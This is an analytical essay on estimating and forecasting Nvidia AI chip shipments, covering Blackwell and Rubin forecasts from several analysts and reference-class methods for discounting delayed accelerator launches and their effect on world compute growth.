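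Packaging gives an earlier signal:

packages = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer

In April 2026, KeyBanc expected 650,000 wafers of CoWoS capacity that year. According to GMT8 Press, KeyBanc thought this could support 5.5 to 6 million Blackwells, 1.5 million Rubins and 1 million Hoppers, or about 12 to 13 packages per wafer. Epoch AI puts the start of packaging about two months before Nvidia sells the chips, so a change in packaging orders can be an early sign of a change in sales. But wafer orders can differ from shipments because some packages fail and others have to wait for memory, boards or racks.

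Epoch AI starts from revenue instead:

units = compute revenue × the generation's share / revenue per unit

Nvidia publishes the revenue and often comments on the share, so most of the uncertainty comes from the price. Epoch AI's price range for a GPU in a GB200 system is wide enough to change the estimated GPU count by more than a quarter. This method counts a GPU when Nvidia sells it, which may be months before anyone can use it.

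The three methods can give very different answers. Huang disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October 2025, enough to fill almost 42,000 NVL72 racks. If December's rack output matched November's, Morgan Stanley's figures imply only about 16,300 racks in the first ten months of the year, containing 1.2 million GPUs. Even the racks in its full-year total would hold just under 2 million.

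Some of the missing GPUs were probably waiting in factories, and others went into eight-GPU servers. But Epoch AI believes the NVL72 was by far the most popular form of Blackwell. Either it was less dominant than that, or Morgan Stanley's count missed many racks. Either way, multiplying the rack count by 72 would seriously underestimate the number of Blackwells.

### Six million dies, three million packages

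Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million GPUs because he counted each of the two compute dies in a package as a GPU. Most buyers and analysts count the whole package as one GPU, so the comparable number is 3 million. Dividing 6 million by the 72 packages in a rack gives about 83,000 racks, twice as many as those GPUs could fill.

The disclosure is still the best available check on Epoch AI's model, which gives 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s). That is about 15% too low. Rounding can't explain the difference, because Epoch AI's estimate is equivalent to 5.1 million dies, which Huang would presumably have rounded to 5 million.

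By contrast, Epoch AI's Hopper estimate is too high, at 4.3 million GPUs outside China compared with Huang's figure of 4 million. Epoch AI may therefore have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. At its prices, the extra 300,000 Hoppers represent roughly $8 billion, which would buy about 210,000 Blackwells. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would close a little less than half of the Blackwell gap.

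Lower prices could explain the rest. Epoch AI's figures imply average revenue of about $39,000 per Blackwell GPU. After the $8 billion correction, an average of $36,000 would bring the total to 3 million GPUs. Epoch AI uses prices for GPUs in GB200 and GB300 systems, and notes that the standalone versions are slightly cheaper. It also groups the cheaper, less powerful B100 with the B200. If Nvidia sold many of these cheaper GPUs, Epoch AI's estimate of the number sold would be too low, but the average GPU would be a little slower.

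An error of 15% is small compared with the errors in the early rack forecasts, but Epoch AI was estimating past sales from published revenue, which is much easier than predicting sales a year ahead.

### Rubin forecasts in 2026

Two cuts to forecasts for Rubin appeared within days of each other in April 2026. On 6 April KeyBanc lowered its forecast for the year from 2 million GPUs to 1.5 million, according to Zhitong's *KeyBanc* (2026). KeyBanc's Vinh blamed trouble certifying HBM4 from SK Hynix and, to a lesser extent, Micron, according to Oninvest's *Nvidia could drastically cut back on new chip production*, which relies on Barron's for his note.

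Two days later, TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delay Risks Amid Ongoing Supply Chain Adjustments* (2026) lowered Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments from 29% to 22%. It too attributed the change to supply problems, citing HBM4 validation, a new network chip, higher power consumption and more demanding liquid cooling.

TrendForce and KeyBanc cut their Rubin forecasts by almost the same proportion. If Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments in 2025 are set at 100, TrendForce first forecast 126.8 for 2026, including 36.8 for Rubin. It later forecast 126, including 27.7 for Rubin, so its Rubin forecast fell by 25%. The similarity gives some support to both forecasts, although the two firms may have relied on the same suppliers.

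KeyBanc cut its rack forecast much further, from 12,000–14,000 to about 6,000. Assembly comes last, so a delay can push a rack into the next year even if TSMC packages its GPUs in time. Six thousand racks hold 432,000 GPUs, less than a third of the 1.5 million that KeyBanc expected.

In late November the Japanese bank Nomura lowered its 2026 estimate from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, including any Rubin Ultras, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura cited poor HBM4 yields, scarce packaging capacity and the difficulty of cooling. KeyBanc's original forecast was 23% above Nomura's new figure, and its revised forecast, made more than seven months before Nomura's cut, was 8% below it.

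But Nomura's 1.63 million can't be the number of GPUs Nvidia will have sold by the end of the year. In June the research firm Bernstein estimated a price of about $55,000 for each Rubin GPU, plus about $15,000 for its HBM, according to Bu of Wallstreetcn. At $70,000 each, 1.63 million GPUs would cost $114 billion. Nvidia had sold only $20 billion worth of Rubin by 25 October, and it expected $130 billion of revenue from all its products in the quarter that runs through January.

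Nomura is probably counting chips at an earlier stage. Yang (2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews, describes Nomura's number as a forecast of chip supply. KeyBanc also based its GPU figures on packaging capacity, so the two firms' figures are reasonably comparable with each other but not with Nvidia's sales.

At Bernstein's prices, that $20 billion would buy between 160,000 GPUs, if all were sold in complete racks, and 285,000, if all were sold with only their memory. This overlaps the rough range of 180,000 to 350,000 based on Nvidia's August figures. Bernstein assumed the higher memory prices it expected in 2027, so the number could be somewhat larger. Since 160,000 to 285,000 GPUs would fill about 2,200 to 4,000 racks, KeyBanc's forecast of about 6,000 racks by the end of the year looks attainable.

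TrendForce's reduced share may still be too high if it refers to GPUs sold. Nvidia's data-centre revenue from May 2026 through January 2027 should come to about $317 billion, assuming the final quarter has the same mix as the one before. To make up 22% of that, Rubin would need to bring in about $50 billion in the final quarter, or 41% of that quarter's data-centre revenue. Its share of units would be lower than its share of revenue, because a Rubin costs more than a Blackwell.

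Blackwell grew that quickly in its second quarter, so this isn't impossible. But on 9 November, Lee and Li (2026) reported in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth* that supply constraints were affecting Rubin in the fourth quarter. According to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026), TrendForce itself expected the GB300 to remain in demand through the first half of 2027 and Rubin racks to become the largest part of Nvidia's shipments that year.

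### Why totals were higher than expected

Forecasts of Nvidia's total sales, by contrast, have often been too low. Shortly before the February 2025 results, HSBC expected Blackwell revenue of about $5 billion for the quarter to January and $10 billion for the next, according to Wccftech. Nvidia reported $11 billion and then about $24 billion. HSBC was more optimistic about total revenue than most analysts.

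The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Rubin's first quarter. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion, 6% more than the $109.1 billion analysts expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Data-centre revenue beat its forecast by a similar margin. Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter also beat analysts' expectations, and Kress raised the growth forecast for the following financial year from 70% to 75%.

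Nvidia can sell more of an older product when a new one is scarce, which limits the effect on total shipments. In April, TrendForce cut its combined forecast for Rubin and Hopper by 12.9 units for every 100 that Nvidia shipped in 2025, but raised its Blackwell forecast by 12.1 units on the same basis. Its forecast for the total therefore fell by less than 1%. Nomura cut its 2026 forecast for Rubin by 390,000 GPUs, enough to fill 5,400 NVL72 racks, but lowered its forecast for all NVL72 racks by only 2,000, to 60,000. Unless many of those GPUs were meant for other systems, Nomura must have expected Blackwell racks to replace some of the missing Rubin racks.

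Such substitution also helps Nvidia meet its combined $500 billion forecast for Blackwell and Rubin, which Hsiao reported in *Nvidia sees a US$500bn Blackwell–Rubin pipeline through 2026*. If data-centre revenue grew steadily between the published quarters and Nvidia meets its latest forecast, that revenue will total roughly $540 billion from February 2025 through December 2026. Hopper accounts for perhaps $20 billion to $40 billion of that, so Nvidia should reach $500 billion even though analysts lowered their Rubin forecasts.

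Revenue can also rise because each system costs more. According to Yang, Nomura raised its forecast of worldwide AI server revenue in 2027 by 32%, to about $886 billion, but raised its forecast of the number of servers by only about 5%. Together, these changes imply about 26% more revenue per server than Nomura had assumed. Nomura expects expensive memory and packaging to account for part of that increase, so the extra revenue doesn't represent an equal amount of extra computing.

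Forecasts of total shipments aren't always too low, especially when they count racks. In December 2025, Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast from 60,000–70,000 racks to 70,000–80,000 because it had become more confident in suppliers' capacity. The midpoint of the new range is 25% above Nomura's latest estimate, compared with 8% for the old range.

Replacing new chips with old ones also reduces the total computing power shipped by more than it reduces the number of chips. Bernstein rates a Rubin rack at 3.5 times the 8-bit arithmetic speed of a Blackwell rack. If each Rubin in TrendForce's forecast counts as 3.5 Blackwells, and the few Hoppers are ignored, the April revision lowers the forecast computing power of Nvidia's 2026 shipments by about 10%, although the number of GPUs hardly changes.

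## How to discount an announced ramp

A maker's plan for a new accelerator usually describes what will happen if nothing goes wrong. Turning it into a forecast requires estimating the chance of a delay, how much computing power would be lost, and how much of that loss older chips could make up. The result depends heavily on the supply of older chips.

### Starting from how earlier launches went

People who plan a project tend to think about its parts and how long each should take. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo call this the inside view, and contrast it with the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a procedure for taking the outside view, called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project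 in that distribution.

Kahneman's own example is a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, was then asked about comparable teams and recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years.

Britain's transport department adopted reference class forecasting in 2004. Flyvbjerg used 172 completed road projects and found that planners should add 15% to a budget for an even chance of staying within it, or 32% for an 80% chance. The reference class for accelerators is much smaller, with 20 generations announced since 2009, of which 12 reached volume on time. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls finding good projects with valid data the hardest part of the method, which is also true for accelerators.

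The outside view can also miss extreme events that have no precedent. None of the 20 launches coincided with a war or earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories for months, so a forecaster who worries about such an event needs to estimate its probability separately.

### Why one quarter can cost half a year's output

Suppose a maker plans to ship no units of a new chip in the first quarter of a year, then 200,000, 500,000 and 900,000 in the next three quarters, for a total of 1.6 million. If the whole ramp starts one quarter late, the maker ships nothing in the first two quarters, then 200,000 and 500,000. The year's total falls by 56%, to 700,000.

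A delay of one quarter pushes the last quarter's planned output out of the year, so

share lost = planned output in the last quarter / planned output in the whole period

A steeper ramp puts more of the year's output in that last quarter. If the maker had planned a steady 400,000 a quarter, the same delay would remove 25% of the year's output. The percentage lost is also smaller over two years. If the plan stays at 900,000 a quarter throughout the second year, the two-year total is 5.2 million and the delay removes 17% of it.

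Real ramps can start less steeply than the example. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 200,000 Blackwells in the last quarter of 2024, then 520,000, 650,000 and 890,000 in the next three quarters. A further one-quarter delay would have reduced sales over those four quarters by 39%.

The calculation also assumes that the late ramp has the same shape as the planned one. This assumption is reasonable if the delay comes from the chip or its package, since packaging lines can't easily make up lost time. It's too pessimistic if finished chips are waiting for racks, as many Blackwells were in early 2025, because the maker can ship the chips quickly once the racks work.

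### How much older chips can replace

The loss of computing is smaller than the loss of new chips if the maker can sell more of its previous generation:

computing = new chips shipped + r × v × missing chips

Here r is the share of missing chips that the maker replaces, v is the computing power of an old chip relative to a new one, and the total is in units of new chips. An H100 has about 40% of the computing power of a B200 by Epoch AI's measure, which is peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. If the maker replaces all 900,000 missing chips in the example with older chips at 40%, the replacements provide as much computing power as 360,000 new chips. This raises the total to 1.06 million and reduces the loss from 56% to about 34%.

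In 2024, Hoppers seem to have replaced some of the missing Blackwells. Epoch AI's figures for the H100 and H200 rose from 650,000 in the second quarter to 790,000 in the third, when Huang had expected Blackwell to be ramping, and were still at 680,000 in the fourth. They fell to 330,000 in early 2025 as Blackwell took over. It's hard to know how many Hoppers were replacements, since demand for Hopper was growing anyway.

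Full replacement is close to the best case, for several reasons.

A new order for older chips takes five to six months, so a maker that discovers a fault just before launch can't replace the first missing units unless it has spare stock. If replacements arrive only in the fourth quarter of the example, the loss is 46%. Spare stock can reduce that loss a great deal. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers.

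Packaging and memory may also be unavailable. In 2025, the four largest accelerator designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic output, according to Epoch AI. A maker that wants to build more of its old chips could therefore find wafers much more easily than packaging or memory. If a new chip's design fails before packaging, its memory and packaging slots may be available for the old chip, provided both use the same kinds. If the fault appears only after packaging, the failed units have already used up that memory and packaging capacity.

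Customers may refuse the older chip too, or lack the electricity for it. Matching one B200 takes about 2.5 H100s, which together draw 1,750 watts, compared with the B200's 1,200. A company short of power would rather wait for the newer chip. But when computing is scarce, most customers seem willing to accept older chips. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA confirms Vera Rubin launch for Q3 as Blackwell demand keeps climbing* reported that the rental price of an H100 had risen about 20% since the start of 2026, four years after Nvidia announced the chip.

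The bigger the improvement between generations, the less replacement helps. At Bernstein's ratio of 3.5 between Rubin and Blackwell racks, v is about 29%, and a one-quarter delay causes a 40% loss even with full replacement.

### Weighting the possible delays

A forecaster doesn't know which delay will occur, so the next step is to average over them. With full replacement at 40%, the example delivers 66% of the planned computing if it is one quarter late and 48% if it is two quarters late. Suppose the odds are 50% on time, 35% one quarter late and 15% two quarters late. Then

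expected computing = 0.50 × 100% + 0.35 × 66% + 0.15 × 48% = 80% of plan

The table repeats this with odds based on past launches. A product that is cancelled or at least three quarters late supplies no new chips that year.

| Odds | On time | One quarter late | Two late | Three or more late, or cancelled | Expected computing, full replacement | Expected computing, no replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
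| Illustration | 50% | 35% | 15% | 0% | 80% | 67% |
| 18 launches that arrived | 67% | 22% | 6% | 6% | 86% | 77% |
| All 20, with cancellations | 60% | 20% | 5% | 15% | 82% | 69% |
| Nine launches with a date of about a quarter | 44% | 44% | 11% | 0% | 79% | 65% |

The illustrative odds are more pessimistic than the overall record but close to the record for ramps announced with narrow dates. If older chips make up the whole shortfall, changing the odds shifts the estimate by up to 7 percentage points. If no older chips are available, the estimate falls by 9 to 14 points, so finding out whether the maker can build more of its old product is usually more useful than refining the odds of a delay.

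Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Anyone adding up computing across several makers should use the average, 86% of plan in the second row. Flyvbjerg recommends the 50th percentile for an investor with many projects, because savings on some can offset overruns on others. That percentile is less suitable for chips, because the median launch is on time, which would imply no discount, and there are few early launches to offset the late ones. A company that depends on one chip should plan for something worse than the average, in line with Flyvbjerg's advice to use a higher percentile for a single project that must stay within its budget. To be at least 80% sure of having enough, it has to assume a one-quarter delay under any of the four sets of odds, which means 66% of plan with full replacement and 44% without.

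### Adjusting for the launch in question

Details of a particular launch should move the estimate, but usually not very far. One way to limit them is

adjusted chance = record's rate + w × (own estimate - record's rate)

where w is between 0 and 1 and measures how well such judgements have predicted delays before. If the record gives a 33% chance of a delay, a forecaster's own study of the chip suggests 10%, and w is 0.3, the adjusted chance is 26%. For accelerators w should probably be low, since the number of new elements in a product did little to predict which launches were late.

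*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that a downward adjustment without objective evidence may bring back the optimism the method was meant to remove. Flyvbjerg gives the example of one of the city's tram lines, which its promoter estimated would cost about £320 million. Consultants applied the standard additions for rail and got £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They saw little justification for a smaller addition, because the promoter had not used advanced risk analysis. For a chip, qualified memory or racks running at a customer's site would count as objective evidence, but an executive's confidence would not.

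The sizes in the next table are rough judgements.

| Feature of the launch | Adjustment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New kind of package | Add 10 points to the chance of a delay | A fault may appear only in finished units and take at least a quarter to fix |
| New memory | Keep the date, but take 5 to 10% off speed or early units | The maker can accept slower memory to protect its launch date |
| New rack | Keep the number of chips sold, but add one or two quarters before customers can use them | Makers can sell chips before the racks work |
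| Date given as a half-year or a year | Spread the start across the whole period | A late start within the period doesn't count as a delay |
| Upgrade of a proven design | Subtract 5 to 10 points, and give the older chip a higher value | Suppliers already know most of the hardware, and the old product is a close substitute |

The adjustment for an upgrade is small because AMD's MI325X was an upgrade and still slipped by two quarters. An upgrade mainly changes how much a delay hurts the customer. Epoch AI lists the same 8-bit speed for the B300 and the B200, so a customer who received a B200 instead of a delayed B300 would lose no speed by that measure but would get less memory.

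A vague launch date can affect a forecast more than a delay does. Suppose a maker promises a chip for "the second half" of the year and plans to ship 200,000 units in its first quarter of sales and 500,000 in its second. It would ship 700,000 by the end of the year if sales start in the third quarter, but only 200,000 if they start in the fourth. If the two are equally likely, the average is 450,000, 36% below a forecast that assumes the earlier start. The discount should shrink when the maker narrows the date, as Huang did in 2025 when he told Bloomberg that Rubin would arrive in about the third quarter of 2026 (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia hints at early Vera Rubin launch*).

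Reports from suppliers deserve more weight than the list of new parts, because they can reveal what has actually gone wrong. But reports of trouble also appear before punctual launches, as they did for Rubin. The odds of a delay after such a report are

new odds = old odds × (share of late launches with a report / share of punctual launches with a report)

If reports of trouble precede 80% of late launches and 30% of punctual ones, for example, a report raises a 33% chance of delay to 57%. If no report appears by the time one would be expected, the chance falls to about 13%. I don't know the true shares, but a report that names the faulty part and the expected length of the delay should raise the chance more than a general rumour does.

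### From chips sold to chips in use

None of these figures includes bring-up at the customer's site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows how much that delay can matter. It estimates that companies had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, but only 12 million if they take two.

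In May 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by late that year. The full lag from Nvidia's sale to installation may be longer, because Nvidia can record a sale before the cloud company receives anything.

Delays in launch and bring-up should be added as time, not multiplied as percentages. In the example, an on-time launch with one quarter of bring-up leaves 700,000 new chips running at the end of the year, or 44% of the 1.6 million planned sales. If the launch is also a quarter late, only 200,000 are running, or 12.5%. Multiplying 44% by 44% would give 19%, which is too high.

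Some announced plans already include installation time. A cloud company that promises a working cluster by December has presumably allowed for it, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

### One late chip and the world's total

Losing half of a new product's first-year output sounds alarming, but the effect on the world's computing is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. If something delayed every maker by a quarter, the total at any date would be lower by

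1 - 3.3^(-1/4) = 26%

The ends of the interval give 22% and 30%. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a newer estimate, from October 2026, of 2.5-fold annual growth since 2024. That rate gives 20%.

A delay at one maker affects only that maker's share of the world's computing sales. Nvidia's share is a little over 60%. If a new generation was meant to provide half of Nvidia's computing sales in its first year, it would have been about 30% of the world's. A one-quarter delay with full replacement removes 34% of that, or 10% of the world's sales for the year. At 3.3-fold annual growth, one year's sales make up about 70% of all the computing sold to date, so the delay leaves that total only about 7% lower than it would have been. The same delay at a maker with 5% of the market would hardly be noticeable.

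A forecast covering several years may need no discount for ordinary delays. A growth trend fitted to past sales already reflects them, since the H100 and Blackwell both reached volume a quarter late during the period that Epoch AI measured. Extending that trend and then subtracting a typical delay would count the delay twice. A further discount makes sense only if delays are getting worse. For instance, if each two-year generation began to take an extra quarter, growth would fall from 3.3-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and the total after four years would be about 41% lower.

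The timing of generations can still distort a short trend. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth had slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown was not statistically significant and may have reflected a lull before Rubin sales became large. Extending a trend from such a lull would make the forecast too low.

### How published compute forecasts treat delays

Forecasts based on factory capacity don't automatically account for past delays. In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the growth of AI training could continue to 2030. It expected GPU production to grow by 30 to 100% a year, based mostly on plans for packaging and memory capacity. Its median forecast was that the chips available for training would be equivalent to 100 million H100s, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

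That model has no explicit term for late launches and implicitly assumes that a working chip is ready whenever TSMC opens a packaging line. The range is wide enough to cover a delay of a quarter or two, but delays mostly lower the estimate, while uncertainty about capacity can move it either way. Including delays would therefore lower the median slightly. For a question about 2030, the correction would be small compared with the twenty-fold range.

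Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated computing power for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean expected packaging capacity to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 for manufacturing difficulty, including lower yields and the need to change production lines. That left chip output growing about 1.65-fold a year. Improvements in the chips raised the growth in total computing power to 2.25-fold a year.

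The division by 1.2 is a discount for some of the same problems that cause late launches. It compounds, so after three years output is 42% lower than it would be without the discount. This reduction is larger than the effect of delaying everything by one quarter. Dean makes no separate allowance for a late product. The forecast also assumed that Rubin would enter mass production in late 2026, which was about right.

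Dean's totals have not been too high so far. The forecast put the world's stock at 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that about 20 million had been sold. For the end of 2026, the forecast was 40 million, while Epoch AI's expectation in May of two- to threefold growth would mean 40 million to 60 million. The lack of an allowance for delays matters more for the scenario's individual training runs, which Dean dates to the month, because a company waiting for a particular cluster can't use chips that someone else has bought instead.

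Other forecasts may reuse these assumptions. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, along with announced data-centre projects, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that either is right. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend, which is a reasonable warning but doesn't provide an amount to subtract.

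### Slack in the plan and forecasts that were too low

An announced ramp still needs a discount even when the maker has left itself spare time, as Nvidia did with Rubin. The rates in the table come from comparing volume shipments with public dates, so they already include the benefit of any spare time, and a third of launches were still late. Spare time also helps makers meet the announced date more than it helps them deliver the announced number of units or speed.

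The objection is stronger for financial forecasts. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from deliberate misstatement by people who gain from it. A chipmaker may gain from announcing an early launch date, which can stop customers from buying a rival's product, but also from giving a cautious revenue forecast, which is easier to beat. In August 2026 Huang said that demand would support growth well above 70% the following year, but that supply "allows us to confidently deliver 70%", according to Fortune (2026). The company has probably already allowed for problems in that forecast, so applying the odds of a late launch would discount it twice.

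Nvidia's totals have also often beaten forecasts, so a discount might seem to make a low estimate worse. For example, its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, while analysts had expected $92.2 billion. Unit forecasts have also been too low. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis cited expectations of 1.5 million to 2 million H100 shipments that year, and its later data show about 2.7 million H100s and H200s, even though Blackwell was late. The delay probably added some Hopper sales, but Nvidia had already sold 1.2 million of these chips in the first half of the year.

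These errors came largely from underestimating demand and the growth of production. They are weak evidence of whether a new chip will arrive on time, and correcting for them can cancel out the correction for a late launch. If total capacity would have been 25% larger than a forecaster assumed, but a late launch removes 20% of it, the original forecast is exactly right. Correcting only for the launch would make it 20% too low. Forecasters should therefore apply the discount to the new generation's planned output, before adding older chips and those from other makers. They should not cut an estimate of total computing just because a new chip might be late if that estimate rests on past sales or has regularly turned out too low.
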